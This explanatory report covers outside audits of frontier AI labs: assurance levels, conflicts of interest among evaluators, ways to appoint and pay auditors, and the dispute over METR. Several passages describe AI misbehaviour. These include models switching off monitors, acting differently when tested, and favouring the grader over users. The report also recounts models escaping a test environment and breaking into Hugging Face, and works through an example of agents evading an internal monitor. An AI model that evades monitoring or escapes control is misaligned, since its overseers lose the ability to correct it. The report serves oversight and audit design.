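# Third-party auditing of frontier AI labs and information sharing between competitors

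## What an outside audit of an AI lab is, and why competition gets in the way

In a third-party audit of an AI lab, an outside body checks the lab's safety and security claims and practices, using information the lab does not publish. The closest familiar model is the financial audit. A company shows its books to an accountant, who keeps the details confidential and gives investors an opinion they can rely on without seeing the books. Information sharing between competitors is a related practice in which companies that build similar AI systems test each other's models or warn each other about dangers they have found.

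Both practices are young and largely voluntary. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and much of what the public knows about the dangers comes from the companies' own reports. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, since the British and American governments have tested some models before release, though the companies took part voluntarily.

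### Basic terms

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly meet this definition. The paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of frontier labs.

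Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them has the model, so most frontier labs guard them closely and give customers access to the model only through an online interface. Internal deployment means that a lab's own staff use a model, for research or programming for instance, whether or not the lab ever sells it. An outsider who tests only public products will miss any model that the lab uses only internally.

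An auditor can check a lab's risk report against its safety framework, and both against what the lab's staff actually do. A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure as two assessments by the lab's internal teams, one of the model's capabilities and one of the safeguards. A risk report is a lab's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is an early example.

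### Testing, auditing, rival review and warnings

People use "test", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats third-party assessment as a label for several closely related approaches. Four activities are worth distinguishing because each answers a different question. Suppose a lab has trained a model that sometimes switches off the software monitoring it during long tasks.

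Testing the model means giving it many long tasks and counting how often this happens. A test of what a model can do or tends to do is called an evaluation. The tester may re-examine the lab's own tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, or use different methods, which it calls robustness assessment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. According to Brundage and colleagues, most have the same access as an ordinary user, and they rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. A clean result under those conditions is weak evidence. The worst behaviour that testers find shows only that the system is at least that bad, and the lab may change the model a week later.

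Someone auditing the company asks different questions, such as whether the lab's staff had already seen the model switch off its monitor, and whom they told. The auditor also asks whether the safety framework required the lab to delay the release, whether it did, and whether the same model was already at work inside the company with access to its code. Testing the model can't answer these questions, so the auditor needs documents, logs and interviews. A model can pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or runs a stronger model that no outsider has seen. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any lab's safety culture. The closest example they gave was a review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, which they count among the first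 audits at the lowest of their levels of assurance.

In a review by a rival lab, a competitor's researchers examine the model with their own methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's systems in 2025. These reviewers know the technology as well as anyone, but their employer benefits if the model does badly and can learn from examining it closely. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cited a survey of 51 experts that had found little support for such reviews. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Some people following the debate thought the competition was too fierce for that.

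When labs exchange warnings, a lab that catches its model switching off the monitor tells other labs, so that they can look for the same behaviour in their own models. It doesn't have to give anyone access to the model, and no one passes judgement on any lab. Alaga and Schuett list three ways to send such a warning: by direct message, by public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor that several labs share.

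The loose vocabulary already has practical effects. In December 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Both a firm that ran a few tests on one public model and a firm that spent months examining the lab's records could claim to fit that description.

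### The parties

An AI lab knows far more than anyone else about how it trained its model, which tests it ran or skipped, and what it plans to release next. It wants outsiders to believe its safety claims. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that business customers, insurers and investors may all come to demand audits. But the lab also wants to release on schedule, and it decides whether its own model is safe enough while standing to profit from an early launch. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. The lab fears that an outside audit will lead to a leak, a delay or a bad headline, and will burden it with scrutiny that a less careful competitor avoids.

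Non-profit evaluators know how to test frontier models, and those that work with several labs can compare them. Most specialise. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internal workings as well as their outputs. They are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026 METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. Evaluators want deeper access and control over what they publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight such groups founded in December 2025, set out terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on every frontier lab to let outside assessors work inside the company. Under those terms, a lab may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Evaluators' main fear is that a lab will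 not invite them back. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead a lab to deny an evaluator access to future models. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so this is partly a first-hand account.

Commercial assurance firms come from accounting, product testing and security certification. They know how to sample records, document evidence and write an opinion that outsiders can use, and some labs already hire them for conventional security certificates. Far fewer have experience with hazards specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights. These firms want a large market with rules about who may enter it. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the AI auditors. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market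 would protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them with bad work. Both writers would profit from rules that keep cheaper rivals out, but the danger they describe is real, because a lab that wants only a certificate has an incentive to buy the one that is easiest to get.

Government institutes do not need the labs' money, and they often concentrate on risks where the state has its own security expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the two institutes before release has found problems that developers then fixed, but they doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough experts to keep up with the industry. Where labs take part voluntarily,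 an institute also has to worry about losing early access to information about dangerous capabilities.

An institute that is independent of the labs may still answer to politicians in its own government who have their own reasons to prefer one result over another. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

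Rival labs have the staff, computing power and experience to judge a competitor's work, and have probably seen some of the same failures in their own models. But each would like to learn how the others get their results without revealing its own methods. An accident at one lab could also hurt the others, which gives competitors a selfish reason to warn one another. Brundage and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which set back the whole industry, including companies with safer plants.

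### The central difficulty

The people best able to judge a lab tend to receive money from it, have friends on its staff or work for its competitor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people in non-profits and government institutes evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time. Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that an audit requires, and Kahn notes that the labs often hire them away with lucrative offers.

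Outside investigators can have close ties to AI labs. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026, Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

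In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He traces shared funders and a revolving door of staff across them. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook pending job offers. A former employer or a common donor does not prove that anyone softened a finding, but readers cannot rule it out, and an outside audit is meant to spare them that doubt.

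Competition also gets in the way because auditors need information that rivals could use. Training details help an auditor judge whether a model behaves well only when it is being tested, but they would also save a competitor expensive experiments. Records of how a lab divides its computing power show whether safety work gets the share the lab promised, but also where the lab expects its next advance. For its analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR drew on private statements from OpenAI about its expectations and plans, which would greatly interest Anthropic or Google. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors who work for several labs can spread good safety practices between them, but those auditors could also spread training methods.

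Fixing one weakness in an audit can create another. An auditor from outside the field has no personal ties to the lab or prospect of a job there, but may not know what to ask. Letting the auditor see only what the lab selects limits leaks, but leaves the auditor unable to contradict the lab. A competitor's engineers would know exactly where to look, and the lab keeps them out for that reason. Competition also shortens the time available, since a lab that waits for a thorough audit may lose customers to rivals that release new models in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some labs accept audits, the responsible ones bear the burden and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

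### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 2023: ARC Evals, later METR, tests GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 for dangerous capabilities, as Alaga and Schuett record.
- 2024: Governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes, to which AISI (2026) counts ten members.
- 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models.
- 2025: METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage risk report.
- December 2025: Evaluators found the AI Evaluator Forum.
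- 15 January 2026: Miles Brundage launches AVERI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump issues the order behind the review framework that the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks him to publish.
- 18 September 2026: The AI Evaluator Forum publishes its letter on embedded evaluators.
- September 2026: Six companies sign a White House accord on audits and internal controls, reports Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
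- 4 October 2026: Trump announces an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", reports Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces that the six will hire external auditors by 31 December, reports Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

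## Deciding what the audit covers and how deep it goes

The first choice in setting up an audit is whether the auditor will examine the finished model, the training that produced it, the use of models inside the company, or the company's decisions and security. An auditor who examines only one of these can miss problems that would be obvious in another.

### What an auditor can examine

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Such tests can show that a model writes working attack code, or that the filters meant to block dangerous requests fail. They also let a lab compare one model with the next. But when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, as the company explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

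Testing the finished model has three main limits, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the lab monitors every copy in use. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, and behave differently. When Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident of the improvement. For this reason, Apollo argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators should be able to see inside the model.

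The software around the model matters too. OpenAI calls this software the harness and points out that it can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the lab adds a tool or loosens a filter after the test, customers get a system that the evaluator didn't test.

An audit can also examine the training process, in what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. The evaluator studies copies of the model saved partway through training, the tasks it practised on, its attempts at them and the scores used to reward it, as well as how the lab responded to warning signs. This could reveal that the lab accidentally rewarded deception, even if the finished model behaves well in tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers some evidence that this danger is real. It reports that, in earlier work with OpenAI, models could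 increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for as reward-based training went on. Apollo intends to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading labs to commission them. The assessments would also miss anything that goes wrong after training, such as theft of the model's weights.

To audit internal use, the evaluator examines what the lab lets its own models do. Many of these models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with the company's software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether the models try to deceive or cheat at any stage of their development. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found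 several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which testing the model through a customer's interface would not have exposed. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An audit of internal use also gives the public little information about what criminals could do with the version on sale.

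Brundage and colleagues want auditors to take in the company as a whole. Their main argument is that an auditor can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor checks the flagship product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The lab changes the filters, tools or instructions around the model, and the audit no longer describes the system in use.
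- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not. Thieves who take the weights can run the model without any of the lab's safeguards.

At least two frontier labs have had research secrets stolen. To avoid such lapses, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that nobody can account for, which may mean that the lab is hiding a model or has lost track of its own work. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, helps the auditor judge how far to believe it. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a similarly wide scope, including serious incidents,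 and wants several organisations to share the work because no single one has all the expertise.

A company-wide audit still has to include tests of the models, because a company can have good records and careful managers without having measured what its models can do.

### What the labs want from outside assessors

The labs' own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), is narrower. It describes outsiders rechecking the lab's tests, running different ones, or supplying expertise and staff that the lab lacks. The third role is closer to contracting than to oversight. The report says that outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it, and it does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance.

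The Forum's most useful guidance is on how to confirm a lab's results. Assessors can rerun the lab's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. Reruns often reveal scoring errors or show that small changes in wording alter the result. Assessors can also check whether a test measures the right thing. A model that answers questions about pathogens may know a lot of microbiology without being able to help anyone build a weapon. Finally, they can trace a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" back to the lab's evidence, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

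All this happens "where appropriate", and the developer chooses when to bring assessors in and how deep they go. That suits a lab that wants advice but does little to reassure an outsider who suspects the lab has something to hide. Charnock and colleagues recount that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026, when both committed their companies to hosting evaluators with access like that of employees.

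### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same scope can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how long the audit lasted and how much of what the lab said the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at every level look for mistakes and carelessness, and those at the higher levels also try to rule out deliberate deception.

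AAL-1 gives limited assurance. The audit covers one system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an interface, reads its written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditor learns about the company from an organisation chart, a few interviews and written statements by staff. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between a lab's policies and its documents, but it cannot establish whether staff do what the documents describe. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries would not call this an audit. They estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000, but stress that all their cost figures are very uncertain.

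An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor gets partial access to the model's workings, can remove all its safeguards, and sees samples of training logs and records of how the lab divides its computing power. The auditor also reads the lab's full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, and interviews staff in several departments. Other checks include rerunning some of the lab's tests, looking for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and confirming that customers use the same model the auditor was given. This should expose sloppy work, selectively reported results, and rules that staff ignore. A lab could still hide a whole system from the auditor, who must assume that the samples are representative.

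High assurance, AAL-3, requires a lead auditor who stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditor has full access to the lab's models, including their weights, and follows major decisions as the lab makes them. Someone other than the lab pays for the audit. The auditor tracks all the lab's computing power, and so should be able to detect any large training run that the lab has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues still would not expect a very suspicious party to rely on such an audit when the stakes are extreme, because a determined lab might tamper with the monitoring.

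AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to withstand that kind of cheating. Several audit teams, independent of one another, work continuously, make surprise inspections and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. Logs are cryptographically protected so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. This level is modeled on arms control and could be used to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. It could still miss a method of evasion that no one has thought of. An audit at either of the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

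Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier lab and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest, for example, counting a company as a leader if it has produced a system within three months of the best in the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if labs and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreed on methods. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The obstacles include immature tools, such as those for reliably accounting for all of a lab's computing power.

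Buyers and regulators can use the levels to ask how much an audit is worth, but each level sets a combination of access, duration and method, and real engagements mix features of different levels. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI were shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, yet they worked inside the company, which AAL-1 does not require. Apollo's new pilot at OpenAI will last four months, as AAL-2 requires, but it covers only one type of risk. Readers of an audit report therefore need details of what the auditor saw as well as the level.

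### Checking a lab against its own rules

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the lab against, and the easiest choice is the lab's own published safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes reviews in which an outsider assesses only whether the company is following its framework. Such a review can make staff take the framework more seriously and give outsiders some assurance, but it also costs money, puts secrets at risk and may embarrass the company. The paper describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ, for example, in who does the review, what they may see, how much they disclose and what the company does with the findings.

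A lab can pass a compliance review by writing weak rules, and some current rules would be hard to break. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, under which outsiders take part in evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, in which the company promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A lab that invited nobody could argue that it had complied with either. Compliance reviews may even make the problem worse, because strict, precise rules give the reviewer more ways to fail a lab than vague ones do.

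A reviewer can reduce the problem by listing the rules that are too vague to check and any that the lab has loosened since the previous review. But somebody still has to decide what a good rule is. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check the lab against the law, industry best practice and its own policies, and they warn that audits need meaningful standards to work. Those standards are at an early stage. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which some AVERI staff helped write, an early "bronze standard" and says frontier audits need a more detailed and ambitious one.

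Compliance reviews are still worth having. Many of the rules in a framework are specific enough for an auditor to tell whether the lab has broken them, and a lab that ignores its own published rules has told the public something false. Illinois now requires large developers to commission an independent compliance audit every year.

### Trying to prove the lab wrong

Apollo Research starts from claims about safety instead. In the design outlined in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes a safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. The design concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo's follow-up, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a lab must be able to make with confidence in order to continue development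 safely:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting the lab's control.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while working inside the company.
- If the model reasoned about doing so, someone would notice.

Because the evaluator sets this list of claims, a lab cannot avoid scrutiny by claiming very little. The claims also support each other. A single log entry could refute the third claim, that the model never attempted subversion, but clean logs prove little unless the last claim, that subversive reasoning would show up in them, is true. So the evaluator has to test the last claim before relying on the third.

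Apollo is now trying this out in a pilot it announced in November 2026. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining the same four areas, within agreed limits on access. The approach leaves out a great deal, including criminals' use of the model and theft of the weights, though an auditor could write similar claims for those.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab announces, "If one of our AI agents tried to do serious damage inside the company, we would catch it in time." The questions about this hypothetical claim follow those that Charnock and colleagues recommend for audits of internal monitoring.

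The auditor first has to define the terms in the claim. The lab might agree that "serious damage" means stealing weights, sabotaging code or attacking an outside computer system, and that "in time" means within ten minutes. If they settle this after the tests, the lab can choose the definition that makes it pass. The auditor then breaks the claim into statements that could each turn out to be false.

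| Statement | Evidence | People to interview | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent that could do serious damage runs under the monitor. | The lab's list of agents and their permissions, compared with login and computing records | Infrastructure engineers; researchers who launch agents | One agent that can change important code and whose activity never reaches the monitor |
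| The monitor flags at least 95% of seriously harmful actions. | Attacks that the auditor stages in an isolated copy of the system; a rerun of some of the lab's own tests | The monitor's developers; staff who have tried to beat it | A rate clearly below 95%, or one kind of attack that regularly gets through |
| Agents cannot switch off or avoid the monitor. | Permission settings; attempts by the auditor to do it from an agent's account | Security engineers | An agent account that can edit the monitor's settings or delete its logs |
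| Someone reads every serious flag and can stop the agent within ten minutes. | Times of past flags and responses; duty rosters; a surprise drill at night | Staff on night and weekend duty | A serious flag that nobody opened in time, or a duty officer who had to wait for permission |
| Managers do not override these controls to save time. | Records of exemptions; incident reports; internal messages about both | Project leads with tight deadlines; current and former staff who raised concerns | A stopped agent that a manager restarted before anyone had found the cause |

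A lab can get good results on every row and still have a poor overall rate of stopping harmful actions. Suppose the monitor covers 98% of harmful actions and flags 95% of those it covers, and staff stop 90% of the flagged ones in time. If these failures are independent, the lab stops 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%, of all harmful actions, and roughly one in six succeeds. An agent trying to avoid detection could succeed more often by seeking out the places the monitor does not cover.

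The number of tests also matters. If the auditor stages 60 attacks and the monitor flags all of them, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This result therefore only just supports the lab's figure, and only for attacks like the ones the auditor tried.

That last condition is an assumption, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions. Here the lab would have to explain why the staged attacks resemble what a misbehaving agent would do, why the auditor's attempts were skilful enough, and why the list of serious harms is complete. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development where a lab cannot give good reasons. They also think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, so their rule could stop much frontier work.

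Suppose the auditor compares the list of agents with the computing records and finds that one research team has been running its agents outside the monitor for two months. The lab's claim is then false, even if the monitor did well in the staged attacks. The lab can bring the team's agents under the monitor and ask for a new check, or it can limit its claim to the agents the monitor covers. Either way, the auditor should report the original finding. If the lab had refused without good reason to hand over the computing records, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

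Even if the claim had survived, the auditor would still need to say when the result expires, because a new model, a change in the agents' permissions or a different duty roster could make one of the five statements false the next day.

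## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

The auditor in the worked example found a research team running its agents outside the monitor. Whether the final report includes that finding may depend on who chose the auditor, who pays for the next audit and where the auditor hopes to work in two years.

### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious conflict of interest is the fee. If a lab pays more for a good result, the result can't be trusted. A flat fee is better, but the lab still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when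 the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

An auditor's other business with the lab can bias it more than the audit fee does. A consultancy might earn far more by installing a lab's models for its clients than by auditing the lab, and its evaluators would know that. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design.

Owning shares gives an evaluator a more direct stake in a lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a lab from taking part in its evaluation. Such rules matter most for people who have moved from a lab to an evaluator and may still own shares.

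Others may hope to move from an evaluator to a lab. In a fundraising appeal, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, mentioned the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. That pay gives an evaluator on a non-profit salary a reason to stay on good terms with a lab.

Friendships are harder to write rules about. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Working inside the lab may make this worse. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

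Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator too. Many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. An evaluator who expects a catastrophe may read an ambiguous log as a warning, and one who thinks a lab is more careful than the rest may give it the benefit of the doubt. A contract can't remove this bias, but a lab can invite several evaluators who disagree with one another.

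### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several others work for evaluators that would benefit from its terms. The signatories set five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside labs:

- Evaluators are independent of the lab, on the terms described earlier, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts.
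- Each lab hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions, and can speak directly to the lab's board.
- The lab does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. They have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can be confident of keeping their funding.
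- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories do not forbid a lab from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. They want funding that would continue even after a critical report, but do not say where it should come from. They also set no specific rules for shares, job offers or friendships, which fall under the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

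The demand for full editorial control would exclude some recent work. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release. But METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### The dispute over METR

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators, he named METR as an example and cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not.

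The essay starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same if accountants' rules applied to it.

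METR is also small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Gyges exaggerates in doubting that METR has enough model evaluators for a game of poker. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, though not all of them evaluate labs.

METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. METR also has an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors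 meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

Finally, METR's staff work inside Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. A bank cannot ask its government supervisor to leave.

The political attacks concern beliefs as well as money. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading labs. One former Trump adviser suggested bringing in the programmer John Carmack instead. But judging whether a lab followed its own safety rules takes more than programming skill.

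METR's published rules address part of this criticism. Most of its income comes from donations, and it refuses any made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy, as Barnes described it, allowed such gifts within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers. METR acknowledges that the free tokens are "significant" and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. But the funding rule on its website covers labs and their employees and does not mention investors in labs, so it does not resolve Gyges's point about Coefficient Giving.

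METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding that was probably unwelcome to the company. One such finding cannot show that friendship never affects METR's judgement, but it is evidence that METR doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic says.

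Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor. METR itself once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The evidence that METR's conclusions are biased is weaker. Gyges sensibly suggests that METR test for bias by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

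Apollo Research has the opposite policy on payment. It usually asks labs for a market-rate fee, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees from labs would let the field grow without relying on philanthropists, some of whom have stakes in labs of their own. But they make the lab a client, which METR's policy is meant to avoid.

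### Five ways to appoint and pay

A lab can still decide which evaluators to invite, whatever policies those evaluators adopt. Most reform proposals try to change who makes that choice or what the auditor loses by making a mistake.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a lenient auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab hires | The lab | The lab | Its reputation |
| A pool assigns | An administrator, by lot | All the labs, through a common fund | Future assignments, if someone rechecks its work |
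| Licensed firms compete | The lab, from an official list | The lab | Its licence, if the government notices |
| An insurer inspects | The lab, when it picks an insurer | The lab, through its premium | Its own money |
| A public body inspects | The government | Taxpayers, or the labs through a levy | Public criticism |

The first arrangement is becoming normal. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consultancy, would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over the next five years. Anthropic is paying for evaluators it chose. In the same announcement, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also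 helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, the arrangement would break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against evaluators having other significant business with the lab.

One argument for letting labs hire their own auditors is that they can do it now. The other arrangements need a fund, a law or an agency that nobody has yet set up for the whole industry, and a lab that waits for one will go unaudited. Another argument is that auditors in a small field have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator. The White House accord does little to help because, as Desai notes, it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

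### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year. Plants could shop around, and they reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the results.

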